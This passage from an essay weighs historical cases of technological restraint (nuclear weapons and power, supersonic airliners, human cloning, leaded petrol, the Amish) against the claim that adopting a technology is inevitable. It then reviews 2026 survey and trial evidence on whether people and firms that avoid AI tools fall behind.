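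Some of these technologies were easy to decline because they were expensive, dangerous or not much use. That is the usual reply to such cases, but it becomes circular if the only evidence that a technology was useless is that people declined it. In *No True Scotland*, on his blog criticalmaas, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas complains that determinists dismiss awkward historical cases as frivolous or dead ends until nothing could count against the theory. A fairer test is to look at what someone in a similar position gained by keeping the technology. Danger shouldn't automatically disqualify a case either, since a government that gives up something useful because it might hurt other people is showing restraint.

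### Forecasts of the nuclear future

In a televised debate in October 1960, presidential candidate John F. Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963 he told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (transcript, The American Presidency Project).

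| Date | Kennedy's forecast | States with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| 2026 | – | 9 |

These counts include Israel from the late 1960s, although it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and India from its first test in 1974.

Kennedy's forecasts were less wrong than they appear in the table. "Capacity" in 1960 could have meant the ability to build a bomb, which more countries had than had built one. His 1963 forecast was also conditional. It described what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a test ban, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that summer. A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted to prevent what it predicted.

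Other forecasters made the same mistake for decades. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed predictions by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic. Analysts tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, but far fewer wanted one. Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and officials shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that limited the policies they could imagine. But Arms Control Wonk (2009) credits the political scientist George Quester with a cautiously optimistic book in 1973, when other writers were describing worst cases.

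The most detailed warning came after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson asked a group of advisers, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, what to do. They told him the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". They expected that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would follow, and then probably Germany. They thought the rush might begin within months.

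Three of those six countries have nuclear weapons today. India tested a device almost ten years after China did, and Pakistan followed India, so part of the chain reaction did happen, which is good evidence for the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes. But the chain stopped at Pakistan. Japan has never built nuclear weapons, although it has had nuclear-armed neighbours for over sixty years.

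The committee's advice helps explain the difference. For Japan, it recommended reaffirming and, if necessary, strengthening America's existing promise to defend it. For India, it hoped to avoid a formal guarantee, and suggested help with prestigious science projects, support for a larger role at the United Nations, and a review of aid if India went ahead. For Israel, it proposed threatening to withdraw assurances. Japan, the only one of the three with a formal American alliance, was also the only one that stayed without the bomb. Three cases can't prove much, but they fit the observation on Arms Control Wonk that dire predictions have been least accurate for states that depend on Washington for their security.

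### Why most nuclear programmes stopped

Nine of the 193 members of the United Nations have nuclear weapons, but most of the others never had the means to build them, so restraint is better measured among the countries that seriously considered it. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that states abandoned most of them. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built their own weapons, so roughly 21 to 28 of those programmes never produced one.

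South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled six bombs around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and the white government was preparing to share power. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union, sending the last of them to Russia by 1996. Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan, South Korea and Libya stopped pursuing nuclear weapons before building any.

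Alliances stopped some of these programmes by making the bomb less necessary and by letting the United States threaten to withdraw its protection. In the 1970s South Korea sought a reprocessing plant that could have supplied plutonium. American officials warned that the project would put the alliance at risk, and South Korea backed down. A few bombs could not have made up for the loss of American protection.

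Argentina and Brazil had no such protector, but both gave up the option of building nuclear weapons. They were rivals with nuclear facilities that alarmed each other, and the option was worth having mainly because the other country had it. As both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two governments set up a joint agency to inspect them.

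Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Monks (2026) writes in *The five countries that could go nuclear next* that the treaty binds 190 countries and has largely held for a generation, with North Korea the only new nuclear power of this century. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq and Libya joined the treaty and then violated it.

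It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused, because countries that didn't want a bomb had little reason not to sign. The treaty did make cheating easier to catch. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a reactor can produce electricity without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so inspectors can tell civilian use from weapons work fairly clearly. Centrifuges, fuel and reactors are also hard to move across a border unnoticed.

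Cost and moral objections are harder to separate in Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons. Sweden studied them from 1945 and could probably have built them by the 1960s. The armed forces realized that a bomb would take money they wanted for aircraft and ships, while a public campaign and a split in the governing party made building one risky for politicians. Either reason might have been enough. The norm against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945, probably also made them less attractive, because a weapon is worth less if its owner can hardly ever use it.

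Declining nuclear weapons may eventually have been easy for Sweden, but nine governments still think the weapons are worth a great deal of money. Some countries that went without them also had reason to regret it. Ukraine gave up its inherited arsenal in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Scholars disagree about whether Ukraine could have used the weapons as a deterrent, since Moscow controlled the launch codes, but the episode probably reassured few other governments.

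The better objection is that many of the abstainers relied on another country's nuclear weapons, as West Germany, Japan and South Korea did on American ones. A defender of strong inevitability could fall back on the claim that every exposed country needs either its own bomb or an ally that has one. That claim is far more plausible, but Argentina and Brazil are counterexamples. So is Vietnam, which fought a border war with nuclear-armed China in 1979 without a bomb of its own, although it had a treaty with the Soviet Union.

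### The pressure in 2026

Several supports for nuclear restraint weakened in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February. The five-yearly conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty closed on May 22, the third in a row to end without an agreed final document, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026). Hossain (2026), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife*, blames a few states that would not compromise on their security strategies. SIPRI estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in the world in January and expects the number to start rising after its long decline.

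Public support for acquiring nuclear weapons is strongest in South Korea, where a majority want the country to have its own amid doubts about American protection, according to a survey in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026). Polls there have found majorities in favour for more than a decade, but no government has acted on them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judges that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been relatively successful so far, but it studies South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as countries that might decide to acquire them.

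Much of the new demand is for another country's nuclear weapons. Germany and other European countries want arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American bombs already based in Europe. SIPRI researcher Tytti Erasto told the German broadcaster DW that nuclear policy has changed drastically since 2022 in Finland and Sweden, both once known for supporting disarmament. *全球核风险多点升温* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 环球杂志 that is hostile to the Japanese government, accuses that government of planning to weaken its rule against letting nuclear weapons into Japan.

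Despite this, SIPRI still counted nine nuclear powers. An ally's nuclear protection can even reduce the number of states with their own weapons, as it did in the Cold War, provided the protected states trust it. The current danger is that they are losing that trust. If South Korea decided that the United States would not defend it, it would lose its main reason for restraint, and Japan would have to reconsider its own restraint too. Sixty years of restraint disproves the claim that every state capable of building the bomb must have it, but it is weaker evidence of what those states would do without the alliance that helped restrain them.

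### Countries that gave up nuclear power

About thirty countries generate electricity from nuclear reactors. France and Germany are neighbours with similar wealth and industry, but they chose differently. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about 70% of its electricity that way. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and switched off the last three in April 2023.

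*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), an AI Impacts case study by Jeffrey Heninger, quotes an economic estimate of the annual effects of the first half of Germany's nuclear closures. Operating the power system cost $1.6 billion more, extra carbon emissions did $1.8 billion of damage, and air pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths, while Germany avoided about $0.2 billion in waste and accident risk. The reactors already existed and were cheap to run, so Germany was giving up something useful. German voters and politicians still chose to close them, and Germany remained one of the world's largest industrial economies. It could also burn coal and trade electricity with its neighbours, including nuclear France, which reduced the impact somewhat.

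The United States is a less convincing example of restraint. It never banned new reactors, but companies almost stopped ordering them. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, which Heninger attributes largely to safety rules that kept getting stricter, sometimes during construction. He estimates that cheaper nuclear power could save the country $16 billion a year. The sum is

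4 billion MWh × 20% × $20 = $16 billion

where 4 billion megawatt-hours is the country's annual electricity use, 20% is the share that would switch from coal to nuclear, and $20 is the saving on each megawatt-hour. The last figure assumes construction costs much closer to South Korea's than to America's. Heninger finds almost no direct saving if nuclear power replaced natural gas, which had already taken over much of coal's share by 2022. At the prices American builders actually face, a utility needs no restraint to choose gas or wind.

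Those prices are partly a result of earlier opposition. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, notes that until about 1970 reactors got cheaper as companies built more of them, as most technologies do. After that, companies built fewer and learned less, so reactors stayed expensive and fewer people wanted them. Restraint that begins as a political choice can therefore become a commercial one, and later observers may notice only that the technology costs too much.

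Some countries have changed their policies on nuclear power. Italy closed its four plants after a referendum in 1987, and 94% of voters rejected a revival in 2011. In 2025, however, the government proposed a law to allow nuclear power again. Sweden voted in 1980 to phase out its reactors and later dropped the plan. Japan shut down every reactor after Fukushima and has since restarted some. The Belgian parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, the same week that Taiwan shut its last working reactor.

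The reversals are what we would expect under weak inevitability, because countries could return to a technology that others had kept going. They give little support to the strong claim, since Italy had by then gone 35 years without nuclear power and was still a member of the G7.

### Supersonic airliners

Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, roughly half the time of an ordinary jet. In the 1960s many airlines took options to buy it, and aircraft makers expected supersonic flight to become normal on long routes. Congress stopped paying for an American rival in 1971. In 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up their options, and the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. Only Air France and British Airways regularly operated their own Concorde fleets, from 1976 to 2003.

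The ban closed the route between New York and Los Angeles to supersonic airliners, but airlines had little interest in Concorde even over the oceans, where the ban did not apply. Concorde carried about a hundred passengers and burned roughly a tonne of fuel per seat on an Atlantic crossing. A wide-bodied jet carried several times as many people at a much lower cost per passenger, and most travellers preferred a cheap ticket to saving four hours. The objection is therefore mostly right here. Although the ban looks like restraint, declining supersonic flight was the competitive choice, because airlines that flew slower planes gained customers.

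Supersonic flight survived in military aircraft, and commercial interest has returned. The American company Boom flew a small supersonic test plane in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on civilian supersonic flight over land. Lifting the ban will remove a legal obstacle, but Boom still has to show that an airline can make money selling seats on supersonic flights.

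### Human reproductive cloning

When Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, many people expected a cloned baby within a few years. No one has produced credible evidence of one. Dozens of countries prohibit reproductive cloning, and the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States has no federal ban, although several states have their own, so legal prohibition alone can't explain the lack of confirmed cases.

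Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 cloning attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the same general method, with two surviving births from 21 surrogate mothers. A doctor who tried to clone people would have to expect many failed pregnancies and perhaps badly ill children. The people who might benefit are few, mostly those who want a genetically related child and can't have one any other way. Those who decline human cloning don't lose jobs, customers or wars to those who use it.

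Human cloning faces almost no competitive pressure, so it is weak evidence that restraint can survive such pressure. It is also an awkward example of persistence, because no one has shown that the technique works in humans, though companies sell cloned dogs and cats. The norm against human cloning may be less secure than the record suggests, because one determined scientist could be enough to break it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, despite a similar consensus against doing so. A court sent him to prison for three years.

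### Leaded petrol

Almost everyone adopted leaded petrol before anyone gave it up. In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped knocking, the premature ignition that wastes power and damages an engine. The additive was cheap and let manufacturers build more powerful and efficient engines. By the 1970s nearly all the petrol in the world contained lead.

People knew early on that leaded gasoline was dangerous. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, and public health experts warned about exhaust fumes soon afterwards. Companies sold the fuel anyway, and customers bought it for half a century. The danger alone did not make it easy to decline. The harm fell on everyone who breathed the air, particularly children, while drivers and refiners got the benefit.

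In the 1970s, new American cars needed catalytic converters to meet pollution rules, and the lead in gasoline ruins a converter. Researchers also produced better evidence that lead harms children's brains. Refiners could reach the same octane rating without lead for a few cents more a gallon. A refiner who did so alone would have lost sales to cheaper rivals, but a legal limit on lead put the cost on all of them. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

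Poorer countries took much longer to stop selling leaded petrol. Most still sold it in 2002, when the United Nations began a campaign against it, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. The restraint has lasted and probably will continue, since nobody now has much to gain by going back. But many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and any competent chemical company could make more.

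The objection is partly right about leaded petrol. Giving up lead was cheap once there was a substitute, but governments had to force the change, and they did so after leaded petrol had become almost universal. An observer in 1970 could have pointed to its rising adoption and fifty years of success and called it inevitable.

### How the Amish choose

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are the best-known example of a community that decides on each technology separately. They drive horses and buggies, and most do not connect their homes to the electricity grid. But Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), drawing on Kevin Kelly's account, describes furniture workshops with sophisticated tools powered by compressed air.

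Amish church leaders ask how a new technology is likely to affect family, community and spiritual life. Often a few members try it first, and others watch what happens. The result may be a compromise. Many Amish people keep their telephones in a shed outside the house so that calls do not interrupt family life. When mobile phones arrived, some communities tried allowing them only in buggies. Each local church, usually a few dozen families, sets its own rules, so a machine that one group accepts may be forbidden a few miles away.

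These choices have disadvantages for the Amish, though the total is hard to measure. A family without a car has to hire a driver for any long journey. Children normally leave school at about 14, which closes off most professions, and relatives and friends may shun a baptised adult who breaks the rules. The community's ability to decline a technology therefore depends partly on restricting its members' choices.

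In the late 1960s, dairies in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, began to insist that farmers store milk in refrigerated tanks. Amish leaders there allowed the tanks on condition that diesel engines powered them and the dairies did not collect milk on Sundays. Some stricter groups refused and sold their milk in cans to cheese makers for less money. The Lancaster farmers had to accept refrigeration to compete in the fresh milk market, but they could do so without connecting to the electricity grid that usually came with it.

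There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years because they have large families and most of their children stay. But they also rely on the society around them. They use public roads and hospitals, sell to customers who use modern technology, and live in a country whose army protects them. A whole nation that lived like this would be as vulnerable to foreign powers as Japan was in 1853. The Amish show that a group can decline much of the technology its neighbours use and still prosper among them. Most schools, firms and families are also groups within a larger society, so their situation is closer to that of the Amish than to that of a nation.

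### Where the cases come from

Maas has tried to collect examples of restraint more systematically. He has a longlist of about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more analysis. His published selection includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a proposed Soviet computer network. He found that officials sometimes gave up a technology out of concern about risks, treaties or public opinion, but in other cases they thought it wouldn't work or lost a bureaucratic fight.

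The selection includes some weak cases. It lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Enomoto's evidence contradicts. It attributes the decline of early electric cars to a perception that petrol cars were more masculine, but limited battery range explains it at least as well. It also includes the flying shuttle, although weavers could not have declined it in the thousands of years before its invention in 1733.

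AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then choose a promising one to investigate. Their *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations and about a dozen possibilities the group has not examined.

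Two of the three are nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but ethics boards have long been reluctant to approve them. Korzekwa observes that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well, so they can keep withholding approval even when the potential benefits are enormous.

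The third is geoengineering, in this case cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. On those figures, uselessness can't explain why people declined it. The figures are rough, partly because opponents have stopped the experiments that would improve them. A taboo among a few hundred climate scientists also held back research for decades, until Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist respected within the group, broke it with a prominent paper in 2006. The number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

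Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason to doubt these cases is that it is often unclear who could have collected the benefit. Less warming might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but no company could charge everyone who benefited. Pfizer might have saved many lives with a faster trial without selling many more vaccines. The benefit to society can be a hundred times larger than any one decision-maker's private gain, and passing up a small private gain doesn't show much restraint.

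Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers went looking for successes. Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions has the same problem. Estimating a success rate would require a list of all the technologies that people seriously tried to limit, including the ones they failed to limit. Maas argues that there is also a bias in the other direction, because cancelled weapons are much less well known than weapons that were built. He is probably right, which means that nobody knows whether 160 cases is many or few.

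Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to a proper sample, because historians have looked for all of them, successful or not, and most ended without a bomb. Even this sample may be incomplete, since governments had good reasons to hide their programmes. The count is also either 31 or 38, depending on how much planning qualifies as a programme.

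## Do people and organisations that avoid AI tools fall behind?

Almost any office worker can start using an AI tool today, whereas only a few dozen countries ever seriously considered building a nuclear bomb. Many people who don't use AI tools could easily start, so these tools are a good test of strong inevitability. Programmers have stated this claim most clearly, because AI changed their work early and they argue about it in public.

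### What programmers and executives predict

In January 2026 Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, told other programmers that "skipping AI is not going to help you or your career". He loves writing code by hand and says he doesn't want AI to succeed economically. He changed his mind about the timing after a week with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands by itself. He gave it a design document for changes he had recently made to Redis, and it reproduced his work in about 20 minutes. He concluded that for most projects it no longer makes sense to write the code yourself, except for fun. He later wrote that he keeps repeating the warning to make the change easier for people less prepared than he is.

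Other well-known programmers agreed. Willison (2026), in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, wrote that anyone who dismisses the tools takes on "a very real risk to your future career". McQuaid (2026), who leads the Homebrew software project, wrote that people who find the tools useless or unethical have "not understood how things have already changed". McQuaid treats both views as the same mistake, but someone can know exactly what the tools can do and still refuse to use them on moral grounds.

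In February, Nolan Lawson argued in *We mourn our craft* that a senior programmer who avoided AI would lose out to junior colleagues who used it. They would produce so much more that the boss would ask why the senior programmer earned twice their salary for a tenth of the code. Lawson's readers disagreed with him at length. One called inevitability "industry propaganda", although he said he had typed only about 1% of the code he submitted in the previous six months.

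Lawson's prediction is easier to test than Sanfilippo's. Lawson names a mechanism and a quantity, so evidence could show that he is wrong. Sanfilippo doesn't say when the career damage he predicts will happen or how large it will be, and he also fears that companies will fire programmers who do use AI.

Some executives have made the prediction that people who avoid AI will fall behind come true by requiring their staff to use it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that he expected everyone to use AI, that performance reviews would cover it, and that teams asking for more people must first show why AI could not do the work. That August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who missed a deadline to start using the company's AI coding tools and had no good reason. Those engineers lost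 their jobs whether or not the tools would have made them faster. Such mandates show that avoiding AI can harm a person's career, but they are poor evidence that people who avoid it get less done. They are closer to Winner's self-fulfilling prophecy, because the executives who believe the prediction can also penalise staff who don't use the tools.

### Who uses AI, and how much

Estimates of the share of businesses that used AI in 2026 range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mostly because the surveys count different things. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American employers whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The latest result is in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the official figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with figures from the payments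 company Ramp and the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their firms' use of AI.

| What counts as adoption | Whose businesses | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use in the past two weeks | US employers (Census) | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
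| A payment for an AI product that month | Ramp's US customers | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Current use, as reported by an executive | Four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
| Regular use in at least one function | McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The Ramp figure covers only firms that use Ramp to manage their spending, though it is often quoted without that qualification. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), for example, presents it as the share of "all businesses". The figure also misses free tools. McKinsey's respondents are even less typical, since more than a third work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The Census figure is the best guide to American business as a whole, but it counts a three-person café the same as a bank. Weighting by employment raised the share from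 18% to 32% last winter, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

Large firms are also adopting AI faster than small ones. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) charts the Census results by firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October, while among firms with five to nine employees it reached 21.1%. These figures can't safely be compared with earlier years because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. It reworded the question again in October 2026, after an executive order, to ask about "Super Intelligence".

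Most firms that use AI make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of adopters used it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks they already did. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

The same gap between trying AI and relying on it appears among workers. In August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. In a separate Gallup study, reported that October in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026), 54% had never used it at work. In the online survey behind FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults had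 used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted with only 6.3% of all work hours. "Half of workers use AI" is therefore about right as an estimate of how many have used it this year, but far too high as an estimate of how many couldn't easily do their jobs without it.

AI use also varies widely between kinds of work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about 40% of businesses in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) and 34% in finance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology used it daily, as did 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries Gallup covers, between 8% and 17% did.

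Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) breaks this down by occupation and by task, using answers from nearly 14,000 workers. AI use ranged from 87.3% of computer and information research scientists to 5.3% of animal caretakers. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But fewer than 3% of the tasks in the survey were done with AI by most of the people who did them. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

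Programmers are the main exception to shallow use. The blogger Philipp Dubach cites three software industry surveys in which 90% to 93% of developers used AI coding tools.

### What happened when researchers measured productivity

Software is also where researchers have done most of the measuring. In one of the first trials, which *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises, developers with an AI assistant finished a small web server 55.8% faster than developers without one. In three later field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with access to an assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more.

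A trial from early 2025 gave sceptics a strong counterexample. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The result was sound for the tools of the time, but programmers have since replaced those tools with much better ones.

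METR, the research group that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). This time the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the new trial did not establish statistically whether AI made either group faster.

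However, METR thinks the trial's estimates are probably too low, because the tasks and people that AI helps most were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted to keeping some tasks out of the study in case they had to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), supports METR's view. It found an average speedup of 6%, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

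Asking people directly gives much larger numbers. In a May survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents thought the value of their work had risen less, by a factor of between 1.4 and 2 depending on the wording of the question. The two measures differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little value. Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group.

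The largest recent study comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers two command-line coding agents in early 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) tracked tens of thousands of these engineers for about four months and estimate that those who adopted an agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it.) The gain lasted throughout the study, so it wasn't only due to enthusiasm in the first few weeks.

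Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its engineers also chose whether to adopt the agents, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers worked out what adopters would have done without the agents. The engineers had already had an earlier AI assistant in their code editors for years, so the study measured the effect of adding agents rather than of using AI at all. If the estimate is right, an engineer who kept to the older tools would merge about 81 pull requests for every 100 merged by a similar colleague who used the agents. A manager might well notice that difference, but it is far smaller than Lawson's factor of ten.

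More code doesn't always mean more finished software. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that CircleCI, a company that provides automated build-and-test runs, analysed 28 million of them. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team got 7% less code into the main version of its product. For both figures to be true, some teams must have gained a great deal. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications in software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity in the research on coding assistants, though a typical study used only five. They conclude that the assistants can help but that no simple figure holds in every setting.

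None of these studies covers what the best agents did later in 2026. In July, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer supervising Claude moved the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of the work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

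Neither project had a control group, and both came from companies that sell AI coding tools. The missing control group matters little for judging speed, since no one could write 49,000 lines a day by hand. It matters more for judging how typical the projects are, because an engineer rewriting an existing program already knows what it should do and can check the new version against the old one automatically, while much of a programmer's ordinary work is finding out what somebody wants. These projects show that a company with a large rewrite to do would now be at a severe disadvantage without agents, which is a narrower claim than Sanfilippo's.

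Outside software, the studies are fewer and mostly older. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a company that gave an AI assistant to some of its roughly 5,000 customer-support agents in 2020 and 2021, and found that those agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Novices gained about twice as much as the average, while the best agents gained almost nothing. AI doesn't always close the gap between novices and experts, though. In a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers that O'Reilly describes, AI helped people brainstorm equally well outside their own fields, but when they carried out the work, those furthest from the subject did 13% worse than specialists.

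### What do abstainers lose?

Strong inevitability depends on what abstainers lose. Firms that avoid AI seem to have lost little so far, because most firms that use it haven't noticed an effect on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that 89% said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. These figures include firms that didn't use AI, but even if every firm that reported a productivity effect was a user, only about 16% of users had noticed one.

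The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or 2.25% in the United States. If they are right, the average American firm that refuses AI until 2029 will be about 2% less productive than it could have been. That is about the size of the smaller saving in the freight example, and the company could survive without that saving. The executives may be underestimating AI, as most people have, and they answered before the strongest agents existed. In a few industries, the loss could also be far above the average and large enough to put firms out of business.

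Avoiding AI tools also saves money, which offsets some of what an abstainer gives up. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that in 30 days the heaviest AI user at Meta used about 281 billion tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. At a leading model's list price, that usage could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters can be a very misleading way to measure what abstainers lose, because the firms that choose a technology may already differ from those that don't. This is selection bias. Suppose that 100 well-run firms grow by 5% a year and 100 badly run ones by 1%, and that AI has no effect on either. If 60 of the well-run firms and 20 of the badly run ones adopt it, adopters will grow by an average of 4% a year and non-adopters by about 2.3%. A survey would find that adopters grow much faster, but only because a larger share of them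 are well run.

There is good evidence that such differences exist. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI. At Microsoft, the engineers who were already submitting the most code were the most likely to try the new agent, and Chalfant notes that the benefits of AI at work have gone mainly to people likely to hold senior positions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, says in *Empowering Small Business* (2026) that AI use "is leading to small business job growth". But a growing small business has reasons to hire people and buy software at the same time, so AI use and job growth would be linked even if AI created no jobs.

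Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* also reports that 45% of employees who use AI for one or two purposes say it has made them more productive, compared with 90% of those who use it for seven or more. Kemp warns that people who already find AI valuable may look for more uses. If so, using AI for more purposes might not make someone more productive.

Lost pay is the easiest disadvantage to check. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development and customer support, to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they found no meaningful difference in how earnings had changed between people who took up chatbots and people who didn't. Because they followed the same people over time, existing differences between the groups are less of a problem than in a single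 survey. The study is good evidence that people who avoided chatbots hadn't lost pay by 2024. It is weak evidence about 2026, because the data end before AI agents could do much and Danish pay agreements may slow any effect.

Consultants often cite a 2025 PwC report, which said that advertised jobs requiring AI skills paid 56% more than similar jobs that did not. But many of those jobs involve building AI systems, so the figure doesn't measure what an accountant would lose by never using a chatbot.

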